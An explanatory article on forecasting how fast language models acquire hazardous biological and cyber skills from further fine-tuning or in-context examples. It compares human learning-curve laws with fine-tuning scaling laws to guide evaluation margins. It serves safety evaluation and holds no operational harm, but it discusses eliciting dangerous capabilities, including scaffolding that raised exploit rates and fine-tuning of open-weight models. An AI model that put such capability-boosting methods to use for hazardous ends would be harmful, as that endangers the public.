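# Forecasting how fast AI models acquire hazardous skills from fine-tuning or a few examples

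## What is being forecast, and why one test score is not enough

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. The companies that build the strongest models test them before release for dangerous skills, chiefly those that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The developer compares the score from each test with a capability threshold, the level of hazardous skill at which its own policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. A model below the threshold can be released with ordinary safeguards.

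A test score measures the skill of one version of a model at one time. The model's skill may rise if someone trains it further or shows it worked examples. So if a model scores 40% on a test and the threshold is 70%, an evaluator also has to estimate how much more training would bring it to the threshold. One possible tool is the learning curve, which psychologists have used since the 1880s to plot human learning against practice, though it is unclear whether these curves work for language models.

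Passing a test is good evidence that a model has a skill, but failing is only weak evidence that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests give a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a model that fails may succeed after more training or with better tools. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the bugs in one memory-bug category of the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, called scaffolding. The model then exploited 71% of the bugs on a single attempt and 100% with several.

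That is an extreme case, and Barnett and Thiergart add that scores on other benchmarks have risen gradually. It is also a case of elicitation, which means bringing out a skill the model has but does not show, whereas teaching gives a model a skill it lacks. A low score alone is not enough to tell which of the two a model needs.

### How a model gains skill after the test

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they feed it a very large amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model gives a probability to every possible next token. Training software compares this prediction with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more likely. The software adjusts the weights once for each batch of many passages, and each adjustment is called a step. A full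 pass over the data is an epoch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

Later training can be far cheaper, which creates the forecasting problem. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, targeted set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, trainers collect good answers and train the model to predict them token by token. The answers may come from human experts or from a stronger model, in which case the method is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

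Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need example answers. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training software makes successful attempts more likely. RL suits work where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code, and in principle it can train a model to produce better answers than its trainers could have written. However, the model must succeed at some attempts before RL can improve it.

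In-context learning improves a model's performance without changing its weights. A user puts examples or documents into the prompt, and the improvement lasts as long as they stay there. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that barely fails every component of a dangerous task may look safe in testing, yet could plausibly reach the required level once a prompt supplies what it lacks.

A model can acquire hazardous skills without an attacker, because developers routinely fine-tune their own models after release and skills accumulate from one round to the next. If a developer has published the weights, anyone with the hardware can also continue the training, and nobody can recall the model. For this reason, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls it a key flaw to test only the released version.

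### The forecast as a question

A learning curve plots performance against practice. Practice, n, is the amount of training on a skill, measured in trials for a person and in examples, tokens, steps or compute for a model. The ceiling, C, is the performance that the curve approaches with unlimited practice under a given training method. S(n) is the score after n units of further training, and T is the threshold. The quantity to forecast is the smallest n at which S(n) reaches T.

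The evaluation margin is the gap an evaluator leaves between the measured score S(0) and T to cover later gains and error. If the most determined trainer can use n units, the margin must be at least S(n) − S(0), plus an allowance for error in the estimate. Companies already keep margins of this kind, measured in months or computing power, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes.

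Some invented numbers show what the forecast depends on. Take the model at 40% with its threshold at 70%, and suppose that each unit of practice removes a fixed fraction r of the remaining distance to the ceiling. Then

S(n) = C − (C − S(0)) × (1 − r)ⁿ

and the model reaches the threshold at

n = ln[(C − T) / (C − S(0))] / ln(1 − r).

Suppose three models each score 40% on a test of a hazardous skill, and the threshold for concern is 70%. Each thousand training examples closes a tenth of the remaining gap between a model's score and its ceiling, the highest score it can reach by this method of training. A model with a ceiling of 90% crosses the threshold after about 8,700 examples, and one with a ceiling of 72% crosses after about 26,300. A model with a ceiling of 65% never crosses, at least by this method.

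Ranking models by today's score also doesn't settle which of them needs the larger margin. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of the machine-learning literature, Viering and Loog (2021) show that two learning curves can cross, with one learner doing better on little data and the other on plenty. A single number can't capture this. They also define the learning curve as an average over many training sets of the same size, because results vary from set to set. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model once, on one dataset, may therefore get a result well off the average.

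### Practice in which unit?

Researchers can usually measure human practice by counting trials, but for a model the amount of practice depends on whether they count examples, tokens, training steps or compute. Suppose a trainer has 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, goes through them three times, and uses batches of 50. The run uses 1,000 examples, 1.5 million tokens and 60 steps. By a common approximation, compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations for the run. If the trainer goes through the same examples six times instead of three, tokens, steps and compute all double, but the number of examples does not change. A rule such as "each doubling of practice cuts the remaining error by a tenth" then predicts a tenth less error if practice is measured in tokens, steps or compute, and no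 improvement if it is measured in examples.

Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, distinguishes three kinds of plot that are all called learning curves. Error plotted against the number of examples shows how much experience a learner needs. Error plotted against iterations over a fixed set shows how many repetitions it needs, and error plotted against model size, data and compute together shows how many resources it needs. Novikov argues that calling a learning curve exponential or power-law is meaningless unless the unit is named. Viering and Loog use "learning curve" only for the plot against examples and "training curve" for progress within a run, but many practitioners do not, so a reader has to check the horizontal axis of every published plot.

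The right unit for measuring practice depends on what is scarce. A small group with rented chips and no experts will run out of good examples first, so the most relevant curve for them plots skill against the number of examples. For a well-funded group, the scarce resource may be compute. In RL, 200 tasks with 500 attempts at each come to 200 units of practice if we count tasks, or 100,000 if we count attempts. Policy-makers tend to want forecasts in money or calendar time, but forecasts in those units go out of date. If computing gets cheaper, the same amount of practice costs less next year, and over several months other people also invent better training methods, which changes the curve of skill against practice.

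### Loss, accuracy and hazard

The vertical axis needs as much care. During training, software tracks the loss, which for a language model is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Loss registers small changes that accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, can miss. For example, training might raise the probability of the right answer to a multiple-choice question from 5% to 25% while a wrong answer stays at 35%. The loss on that question falls from 3.0 to 1.4, but accuracy stays at zero because the wrong answer is still more likely. If a little more training takes the right answer to 36% and the wrong one to 30%, the loss falls only from 1.4 to 1.0, but the model now answers correctly. Novikov makes the general point that pass/fail scoring can turn an exponential curve into an S-shaped one, with a slow start that was not present in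 the underlying learning.

Hazard is even harder to infer from a test score. Evaluators can't ethically ask a model to help build a weapon and see whether the weapon works, so they use a proxy, a harmless test whose score stands in for the hazardous skill. Someone then has to decide which proxy score corresponds to the threshold, which is hard when the threshold is something like "meaningfully" helping an amateur, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for testing open-weight models, multiplies a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its score on benign ones. The paper notes that this product overstates the danger if models do worse on the dangerous questions than on the benign ones. Cybersecurity has many benchmarks, but *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of them, warns that their scores share no common scale and do not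 estimate the probability of a real incident.

Biology has the best evidence on how wide the gap can be. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, on computer-based tasks, novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models often did even better working alone, so the novices weren't using the models' full abilities.

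Results differed in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices worked without human guidance for eight weeks on tasks that model an advanced virology workflow. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

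Nine completions are too few to show whether AI helped or hurt. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The AI group also made more progress, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. Still, nobody would have predicted from the benchmark scores alone that the success rate would be 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it.

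One natural explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, which comes only from hands-on work. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' transcripts and found that incorrect advice was a second explanation. Models from mid-2025 frequently gave incorrect advice, while models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. If bad advice caused a large part of the gap, some of the gap has already closed, and the proxy score that corresponds to a given real hazard has changed. A forecast of when a model will cross 70% on a proxy could therefore be right and still fail to predict when the model becomes dangerous.

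As a partial remedy, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that researchers rate how similar a proxy is to the task of concern along several dimensions, and first check that the proxy predicts performance on other, related safe tasks. This gives some reason to trust the proxy, but predicting performance on the dangerous task from safe ones is still an extrapolation.

### Why borrow curves from people?

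The direct way to learn S(n) is to fine-tune a model for the hazardous skill and test it as it improves. This costs money and leaves the evaluator with a more dangerous model. If the shape of the curve is known, a few cheap early measurements might be enough to estimate the rest of it.

Research on human skill seems to offer a general law of how performance improves with practice. *Seer* (2026), a work on fitting learning curves, quotes a review of skill experiments going back to 1926. The reviewers tested a dozen kinds of skill and reported "a ubiquitous quantitative law of practice". Under this power law, each doubling of practice cuts the remaining error, or the excess time a task takes, by the same fraction. On logarithmic axes the points fall, in the reviewers' words, "more or less" on a straight line.

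Novikov gives a theoretical reason to expect the same shapes in machines. His simplest learner masters a situation the first time it comes up, and its score is the probability that it has already met the next situation. If all situations are equally common, the curve is exponential, so each added unit of practice cuts the remaining error by the same fraction. If a few situations are common and many are rare, the same learner's curve is a power law. On this account, the shape depends mostly on the task, so a person and a model that face the same mix of situations should have similar learning curves.

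The argument is attractive, but Novikov himself points out that the model leaves out transfer between skills and generalisation to new cases. Language models are useful mostly because of these two abilities. Viering and Loog note a related mismatch in what the two fields measure. Hermann Ebbinghaus, whose 1885 study of memory began this line of research, tested recall of syllables his subject had already studied, and productivity studies measure how long the same job takes when repeated. Machine-learning researchers instead care about performance on items the model has never seen.

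Three further differences could invalidate the analogy, and pretraining is the most serious. A person memorizing meaningless syllables starts with almost no relevant knowledge, whereas a language model has already read a vast amount of text before its first fine-tuning example, some of it perhaps about the skill in question. The model's first trial may correspond to a person's first or ten-thousandth, and the evaluator usually doesn't know which. Novikov recounts that the psychologist Edwin Guthrie argued in 1935 that there is no general learning curve because everything depends on the learner's prior experience. That objection applies even more strongly to language models.

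Models also learn in large batches. A person adjusts after each attempt, but a model in the run described earlier averages the corrections from 50 examples and changes once, so nothing in its training quite corresponds to a trial. The trainer also chooses the size of each change. In Novikov's analysis of one standard training method, a constant step size leaves a residual error proportional to that size, while a suitably shrinking step size lets the error fall towards zero. Part of an apparent limit on the model's ability may therefore come from a setting that the next trainer can change.

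Every human novice has to practice a skill, however many experts already exist, but once one model has the skill, people can copy its weights with almost no effort. Novikov's mathematics includes two measures of a group's experience: the probability that every member has mastered the next situation, and the probability that at least one has. Something close to the first is useful to a hospital training its surgeons. For a hazardous skill in a model that people can copy, the second is the one to forecast, and a curve averaged over many learners will overestimate how long the first of them takes to acquire the skill.

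## Power-law and exponential curves in human practice

Psychologists have mostly fitted one of two formulas to the learning curves of people who repeat a task. Both give T, the time a person takes to do the task after n trials of practice. The power law is

T = A + B(n + E)^−c

and the exponential law is

T = A + B exp(−rn),

where exp(−rn) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −rn. A is the time the person would approach with unlimited practice, so it plays the part that the ceiling C plays for a test score. B sets how much time practice can save. In the exponential law, B is the whole excess over A before the first trial, and in the power law it is the excess at the point where n + E equals 1. The constants c and r set the speed of learning, and E stands for practice the person had before the experimenter started counting. The rule applied earlier to three models that score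 40% is an exponential law as well, written for a score that rises instead of a time that falls.

The two laws differ most in their relative learning rate. This is the improvement per trial divided by the improvement still possible, or −(dT/dn)/(T − A). For the power law, dT/dn is −cB(n + E)^(−c−1). Dividing by T − A, which is B(n + E)^−c, leaves

c/(n + E),

a rate that falls as practice accumulates. For the exponential law, dT/dn is −rB exp(−rn), and dividing by B exp(−rn) leaves r, which never changes.

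A power-law learner with c = 0.5 and no earlier practice closes 5% of the remaining gap per trial at trial 10, but only 0.05% at trial 1,000. Halving the gap takes four times as much total practice, so the gap left at trial 100 halves by trial 400 and again by trial 1,600. An exponential learner with r = 0.01 closes about 1% of the remaining gap on every trial, so the gap halves every 69 trials.

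### How the power law became standard

The power law first appeared in 1926, in Snoddy's study of people tracing a maze they could see only in a mirror. Others later rediscovered it, and textbooks on human performance featured it. Researchers on learning curves used exponential and other formulas and largely ignored it, and a 1978 review dismissed it.

Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, two computer scientists at Carnegie-Mellon University, changed that with a chapter in *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981), edited by John R. Anderson. They had come across the law while studying how people use computers. Most psychologists who knew of the law associated it with perceptual and motor skills, and Newell and Rosenbloom wanted to show that it holds for all kinds of practice. Their chapter is the review quoted earlier that called the law ubiquitous.

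According to *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018), Newell and Rosenbloom compared the power law with an exponential law using data from 15 experiments on motor skills, simple decisions about perception and memory, complex routines and problem solving. They averaged each data set across its participants and fitted both laws to the averages. The power law fitted better in all 15.

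Almost all of this evidence is about speed. Newell and Rosenbloom focused on the time people took to finish a fixed task and treated quality as constant, because people can trade accuracy for speed. They noted that the law also seemed to hold for other measures of performance. But the core finding is about people getting faster at tasks they can already do, while an evaluator of hazardous skills usually wants to know when a model will first be able to do a task.

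In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) explained the law by proposing that people gradually learn to handle groups of elements, or chunks, as single units. They tested the idea on a reaction-time task with 1,023 possible signals, one for each way to light at least one of ten lamps. If all the signals are equally common, a given pattern on two neighbouring lamps appears about every fourth trial, but a given pattern on all ten appears once in 1,023. Small chunks therefore become useful sooner and more often than large ones, so further practice brings smaller gains. A program that learned in this way needed fewer processing cycles as it practised. Novikov's later account of common and rare situations relies on much the same idea.

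Another influential theory, Gordon Logan's instance theory, holds that each trial leaves a memory, and that the first memory to be retrieved supplies the answer. The more memories there are, the faster the first retrieval is likely to be. Evans and colleagues note that the power law is a core tenet of this theory, so evidence against the law would also count against the theory.

### The exponential law for individuals

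Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) challenged the power law in *The Power Law Repealed*, objecting that the case for it rested on averages. They instead analyzed individual learners, using 40 data sets from 24 experiments, with 475 subjects and 7,910 learning series. A learning series is the record of one person's times in one condition, sometimes on a single item, so each person contributed about 17 on average.

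They fitted both laws to each series separately by least squares, choosing the constants that minimised the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the observed times. In their main comparison they set E to zero, so both laws had three constants. The exponential law fitted better in every data set that had not been averaged, though not in every series. Evans and colleagues report that it fitted better for the majority of participants and conditions across 17 data sets. Averaging the data shifted the results back towards the power law.

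Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort also proposed a hybrid called APEX. Anglim (2011), in a doctoral thesis on skill acquisition, gives its formula, which in the symbols used here is

T = A + B exp(−rn) n^−c.

APEX has a relative learning rate of r + c/n. Early in practice c/n dominates and the curve looks like a power law, but the rate then levels off at r instead of falling towards zero. In the survey, APEX did better than a power law with E allowed to vary. So even where an individual's relative learning rate falls at first as a power law predicts, it seems to stop falling later.

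### How averaging makes a power law

A group of people can follow the exponential law exactly and still produce an average that follows the power law exactly. Suppose that everyone has the same A and B, and that people differ only in their learning rate r. Let r vary from person to person according to a gamma distribution, a common distribution for positive quantities, with shape k and scale s. Its density is

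r^(k−1) exp(−r/s) / (Γ(k) s^k),

where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean rate is ks, and the standard deviation is the mean divided by √k, so a small k means that people differ a lot.

After n trials a person with rate r still has the fraction exp(−rn) of the original gap to close. To find the group's mean, multiply this fraction by the density and integrate over all values of r. The two exponentials combine into exp(−r(n + 1/s)), and the integral of r^(k−1) exp(−r(n + 1/s)) is Γ(k)(n + 1/s)^−k. Cancelling Γ(k) and collecting the powers of s gives

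mean of exp(−rn) = (1 + sn)^−k.

This is a power law with c = k and a prior-practice term E = 1/s, although no individual in the group follows a power law or had any prior practice.

This happens because fast learners soon close most of their gap and then contribute little to changes in the average. The remaining average gap increasingly comes from slow learners, so the group seems to be getting worse at learning even though every member learns at a constant relative rate.

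The distortion can be large. With k = 1 and s = 0.02, the mean rate is 2% per trial and the average gap after n trials is 1/(1 + 0.02n). The average falls to 5% of its starting value at trial 950, but the median learner reaches that level by about trial 216 and the fastest tenth within about 65 trials. An evaluator who had only the average curve would overestimate how long the fastest tenth take by a factor of nearly 15.

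The effect of averaging can also be small. If k = 25, so that rates vary by only 20% around the same mean, the average gap at trial 150 is 5.9% of the original, against 5.0% for a person who learns at the mean rate. With k = 1 it is 25%. Averaging is therefore a serious objection to the power law only where people, or the items they practise, differ widely in how fast they improve. Researchers can also avoid the problem by taking the logarithm of each person's remaining gap before averaging. The mean of −rn across people is minus the mean rate times n, which again gives an exponential law. This method requires a good estimate of each person's A.

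Anglim points out that group curves are useful for predicting a group's future productivity, and for that purpose the slow learners belong in the calculation. But it is a mistake to assume that any individual's learning curve has the same shape as the average.

### A slow start

Both laws assume that improvement is fastest at the very beginning. Some people start slowly and then speed up, for example when they stop working out each answer and begin to remember it. Evans and colleagues added a constant, τ (tau), to allow for this. Their delayed exponential law is

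T = A + B(τ + 1)/(τ + exp(rn)).

With τ = 0, the delayed exponential reduces to the ordinary exponential. Its relative learning rate is r/(1 + τ exp(−rn)), which rises from r/(1 + τ) towards r. If τ is greater than 1, improvement is slow at first, fastest at n = (ln τ)/r, and then slow again. Replacing exp(rn) with n^r gives their delayed power law.

The new law let them address two weaknesses in the 2000 survey. First, a slow start worsens the power law's fit more than the exponential's, because the power law drops more steeply in the first trials. Second, the exponential might have fit better because it was more flexible, since two formulas with the same number of constants can still differ in how easily they fit noise.

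Evans and colleagues reanalysed 17 of the data sets, each with between 4 and 36 people, on memory search, counting, mental arithmetic, alphabet arithmetic, visual search and motor learning. They estimated each person's constants separately instead of averaging the curves, but assumed that the constants within an experiment came from a common distribution, so that the other participants' data informed the estimates for people with few data. They compared the laws by estimating how well each would predict an observation left out of the fit, which penalises needless flexibility.

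| Law | Data sets (of 17) in which it predicted best |
|---|---|
| Delayed exponential | 11 |
| Exponential | 4 |
| Delayed power | 2 |
| Power | 0 |

Nine of the delayed exponential's 11 wins were strong by Evans and colleagues' standard, and the other two were tentative. Both wins for the delayed power law came from mental arithmetic, and one of those was very tentative. In the other, the plain exponential had beaten the plain power law, but the power law won once it allowed for a slow start. Evans and colleagues had suspected that slow starts could confound the comparison in this way, and they found it in one of the 17 data sets.

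They conclude that there is no reason to keep using power functions to describe practice, and the evidence supports them for laboratory tasks of this kind. But the tasks were short and well defined, and the analysis used only the times of correct answers. In an eighteenth data set, chosen because people in it often switched abruptly to a better method, the delayed exponential again fit better than the other functions but did not describe the data adequately.

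### What remains of the case for the power law

The power law does not depend entirely on averaging across people, since the first curve that Newell and Rosenbloom present, from Snoddy's mirror tracing, belongs to a single subject. Evans and colleagues also tested a version of the power law with a term, E, for prior practice, and it predicted worse than the delayed power law in every data set. A defender could argue for including this term because the subjects in these experiments were not beginners.

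A stronger defence of the power law applies the derivation above to one person. A complex skill has many components, and a person may master some faster than others. If each component improves exponentially and the rates vary widely, the person's total time follows something close to a power law, which then truly describes that individual. Karl Newell (not Allen Newell), Mayer-Kress and Liu take roughly this view in *Human learning*. They treat performance as a sum of exponential processes with different time scales and report that such a sum can match the traditional power law so closely that no difference is detectable in the data. However, they suspect that the power law is a special and perhaps idealised case.

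Evans and colleagues allow for this too, and suggest that the mental-arithmetic exceptions may reflect learning on several time scales. Others have argued that the power law holds separately for each strategy a person uses. On either view, the shape of the curve depends on how varied the task is. Pressing one sequence of keys is close to a single component, while planning an experiment or breaking into a network involves many. A benchmark score also combines many components, because it averages over questions that a model may learn at very different speeds. The exponential's better fit in simple laboratory tasks is therefore weaker evidence about these more varied skills than the count of 15 data sets out of 17 might suggest.

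### Extrapolating from early practice

Two curves can agree closely over the observed trials and part company afterwards. Evans and colleagues give the constants they fitted to one person who practised a complex sequence of key presses for about 800 trials. Putting those constants back into the two laws gives these times in seconds:

| Trial | Exponential law | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 15.9 |
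| 100 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| 400 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 800 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 8,000 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 80,000 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

From trial 100 to trial 800, the curves stay within about 0.6 seconds of each other. But the exponential approaches a limit of 1.7 seconds, while the power law approaches about 0.1 seconds, which is implausibly fast for a whole sequence of key presses. The power law also gives an implausible time of 15.9 seconds for the first trial.

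Suppose someone wants to know when this person will reach a target time. For a target of 2.0 seconds, the exponential law predicts roughly 1,300 trials and the power law roughly 3,500. For a target of 1.5 seconds, the power law predicts roughly 11,000 trials, but under the exponential law the person never gets there. Neither law is always the cautious choice, because the exponential predicts earlier arrival at targets well within reach, while the power law predicts continued improvement long after the exponential has levelled off.

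If the ceiling is known, only the first of these effects remains. Under the exponential law, the earlier model with a ceiling of 90% crosses its threshold after about 8,700 examples. Under a power law with the same ceiling, the same initial rate and c = 0.5, it crosses after about 24,900. With a ceiling of 72%, it crosses after 26,300 examples under the exponential law and 1.2 million under the power law. An evaluator who wrongly assumes a power law here will leave far too small a margin.

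A good fit is limited help in choosing between the laws. Evans and colleagues' criterion measures how well a law predicts an observation removed from the series while its neighbours remain. Forecasters have the harder task of predicting trials beyond the last one observed. Early data are also the noisiest, because people's times vary most when they are slowest. Roessingh and Hilburn (2000), in *The Power Law of Practice in adaptive training applications*, took up the question because their own learning curves did not agree with Newell and Rosenbloom's findings.

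A delayed start produces the most worrying error for a safety forecast. One person in the alphabet-arithmetic data, who checked sums such as F + 9 = O, had a delay constant τ of 8.2 and a rate r of 0.0033. On the fitted curve, the first 100 trials close only 4% of the gap between the starting time of 5.7 seconds and the limit of 0.84. A forecaster who knew that limit exactly and projected an ordinary exponential from those 100 trials would predict about 3.5 seconds at trial 1,500. The fitted curve is at 1.1 seconds by then, and it falls fastest at about trial 640, well after the trials the forecaster used.

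## How model performance changes with the amount of fine-tuning data

Researchers who study language models also start from a power law, though usually for loss instead of time. They fine-tune copies of one model on different numbers of examples, D, measure each copy's loss on examples kept out of training, and fit

L = B/D^b + E.

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, whereas in the human formulas it stood for prior practice. B and b correspond to B and c in those formulas, and L − E is the excess loss.

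The formula is inaccurate for small fine-tuning sets. As D approaches zero, B/D^b grows without limit, but a pretrained model has only a modest loss before any fine-tuning. Small sets matter here because a group with no experts would struggle to collect a large one.

### The rectified scaling law

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, measured how models perform after fine-tuning on different amounts of data, including small amounts. They fine-tuned 30 models with between 100 million and 7 billion weights on English–Chinese translation, paragraph summarisation and a mixed collection of instructions. The training sets ranged from 200 examples to about 1.6 million, each twice the size of the one before. They repeated the fine-tuning three times at each size, using different random subsets, and searched for good training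 settings each time.

On logarithmic axes, the loss curves started almost flat, gradually steepened, and then ran roughly straight. Lin and colleagues call the first part the pre-power phase and the second the power phase. The simple law cannot produce this pattern, because on logarithmic axes its curve is steepest at the start and can only flatten. They therefore added one constant:

L = B/(D_l + D^b) + E.

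D_l, the "pre-learned data size", represents what the model learned in pretraining. With no fine-tuning data, the loss is now B/D_l + E, which is finite. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the excess loss is −b × D^b/(D_l + D^b). It starts at zero and approaches −b, the slope of the simple law, as D grows.

In an invented example with D_l = 100 and b = 0.5, 100 examples remove 9% of the excess loss, 10,000 remove half, and a million remove 91%. The formula adds D_l to D^b, so removing half the excess loss takes D_l^(1/b) examples, or 10,000 here. D_l itself is not a number of examples, despite its name.

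Early improvement is slow per doubling of the data but faster per example than later improvement. In the same invented case, each of the first 100 examples removes about 0.09% of the original excess on average, and each of the next 9,900 removes about 0.004%. So if b is below 1, the apparent delay comes from the logarithmic axis, and the rectified law doesn't describe a slow start of the kind Evans and colleagues found in people.

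The rectified law had an average fitting error of 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the older law. Lin and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving the older law an extra exponent, so that both had four constants. But these errors measure only how closely each formula matches the points used to fit it. The models are also small by current standards, and the formulas describe loss rather than success at a task.

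The early phase lasted longer on harder tasks and ended sooner for stronger models. Almost every model had entered the power phase by the time its loss fell below 2.2, a value that Lin and colleagues cannot explain. If the pattern extends to today's much stronger models, their early phase may end within a few hundred examples on many tasks.

### Choosing a model from small runs

Lin and colleagues wanted to use the law to predict which of many models would do best after fine-tuning on the full dataset, without fine-tuning them all on it. Their method, Accept then Stop, fine-tunes each model on the largest training set the budget allows, then keeps halving the set. After three runs, it fits a straight line to the losses on logarithmic axes. It accepts each new point until one lies more than five standard deviations off the line, a sign that the runs have reached the early phase. It then extends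 the line to predict the model's loss on the full dataset.

They tested it with budgets from 1/8 down to 1/512 of the data. The table gives the average correlation between each method's ranking score and the models' true performance after full fine-tuning.

| Method | Instructions | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept then Stop | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Performance after fine-tuning on the subset | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
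| Performance before fine-tuning | −0.11 | 0.07 | −0.49 |
| Number of weights | −0.21 | 0.36 | −0.24 |

On summarisation (third row), the models that did better before fine-tuning tended to do worse after it, which is a problem for anyone who sets margins by a model's current score.

Fitting the whole rectified law was less reliable than extending a line with Accept then Stop. At the smallest budget, the full law reached an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.66 for Accept then Stop and 0.52 for the older law. A formula with four constants can match a full curve closely but still predict poorly when fitted to only a few noisy points.

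Accept then Stop does poorly when every available run falls in the early phase, which could easily happen in low-budget safety tests. In the invented example above, a line through the losses at 100 and 400 examples predicts that 59% of the excess will remain at 100,000 examples. The true figure is 24%, so the evaluator would leave too small a margin.

### Accuracy instead of loss

Capability thresholds concern what a model can do, so an evaluator would prefer a law for task scores. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fitted one. They fine-tuned models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on mathematics, coding, multi-step questions and instruction following, mostly with between 100 and 10,000 examples. Accuracy in per cent, P, closely followed

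P = kD^c.

The earlier power laws described the remaining error, but this one describes accuracy, in percent, as k × D^c, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples. For the 8-billion-weight Llama-3 model on school mathematics problems, k was 19.47 and c was 0.13, so each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 9.5% of its current value. The formula gives 48% at 1,000 examples, and the model scored 46.5%.

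Such a curve has to fail eventually, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The fit for the 8-billion-weight model passes 100% at about 278,000 examples, and the fit for the 70-billion-weight version passes it at about 30,000, only four times the size of the training set. The formula also gives a score of zero with no examples, so it cannot account for any ability the model had before fine-tuning.

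A power law in the remaining error never predicts a score above 100%. If such a curve matches the smaller model's fitted scores at 100 and 7,500 examples (36% and 62%), it stays within four percentage points of the original curve between those two points. At 278,000 examples, it predicts 76% instead of 100%. It is hard to tell the two curves apart using data from the range that Raghavendra and colleagues studied, although the curves imply very different margins.

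*EvoLM* (2025) fine-tuned models with a billion weights on 50,000 to 400,000 examples, and their scores on tasks like those in the training data rose throughout that range. Gains therefore continued far beyond 10,000 examples, but many formulas fit a rising curve. In contrast, *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that five models did best with 240 examples and often got worse with more. None of the laws above allows a decline. An evaluator who fine-tunes once, on the largest available set, could miss the model's best score.

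### How the choice of score changes the curve

Pass rates show less of a model's progress when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get each one right without going back. If the loss per step is ℓ, the chance of one correct step is e^−ℓ and the chance of 20 in a row is e^−20ℓ. Let the loss follow a simple power law with B = 4, b = 0.5 and E = 0.

| Examples | Loss per step | Single steps correct | Whole tasks passed |
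|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 400 | 0.2 | 82% | 2% |
| 1,600 | 0.1 | 90% | 14% |
| 6,400 | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 25,600 | 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

The loss halves with each row. But an evaluator who tested the model on 50 whole tasks after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and on another 50 after 400, would probably see at most one pass each time and might conclude that fine-tuning doesn't work. Increasing the data another sixteenfold raises the pass rate to 37%. Scoring each step separately would have shown the progress from the start.

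A small loss that training cannot remove also matters more on long tasks. If E were 0.05 per step, the pass rate could never exceed 37%, however much data the trainer used.

However, loss is not a safe substitute for task scores, because it can worsen while they hold steady or improve. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on four commercial datasets. With 5,000 examples, loss on held-out data was lowest after about two passes and then rose, by 40–120% on the harder tasks after eight passes. Yet an automated judge's scores for the models' answers held steady or rose. The training answers had been selected to satisfy that judge, which may have inflated the scores of models trained for more passes.

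Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, where they varied the amount of pretraining before fine-tuning models to translate. When the pretraining text matched the translation task poorly, more pretraining sometimes made translations worse even as the loss on that task kept falling.

When O'Neill and colleagues held the model, dataset and fine-tuning method constant, runs with lower loss generally scored better, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. The relationship did not hold across model families, so an evaluator who forecasts loss would need to work out separately for each model how loss relates to the hazardous skill.

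### One smooth curve from many separate skills

The averaging that turns individual exponentials into a power law for a group of people could also happen within one model, across the questions of a benchmark. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show this with repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. They confirmed this for each problem. But the negative logarithm of the average success rate across all the problems followed a power law in k, because a few problems had extremely small p and dominated the average after many tries.

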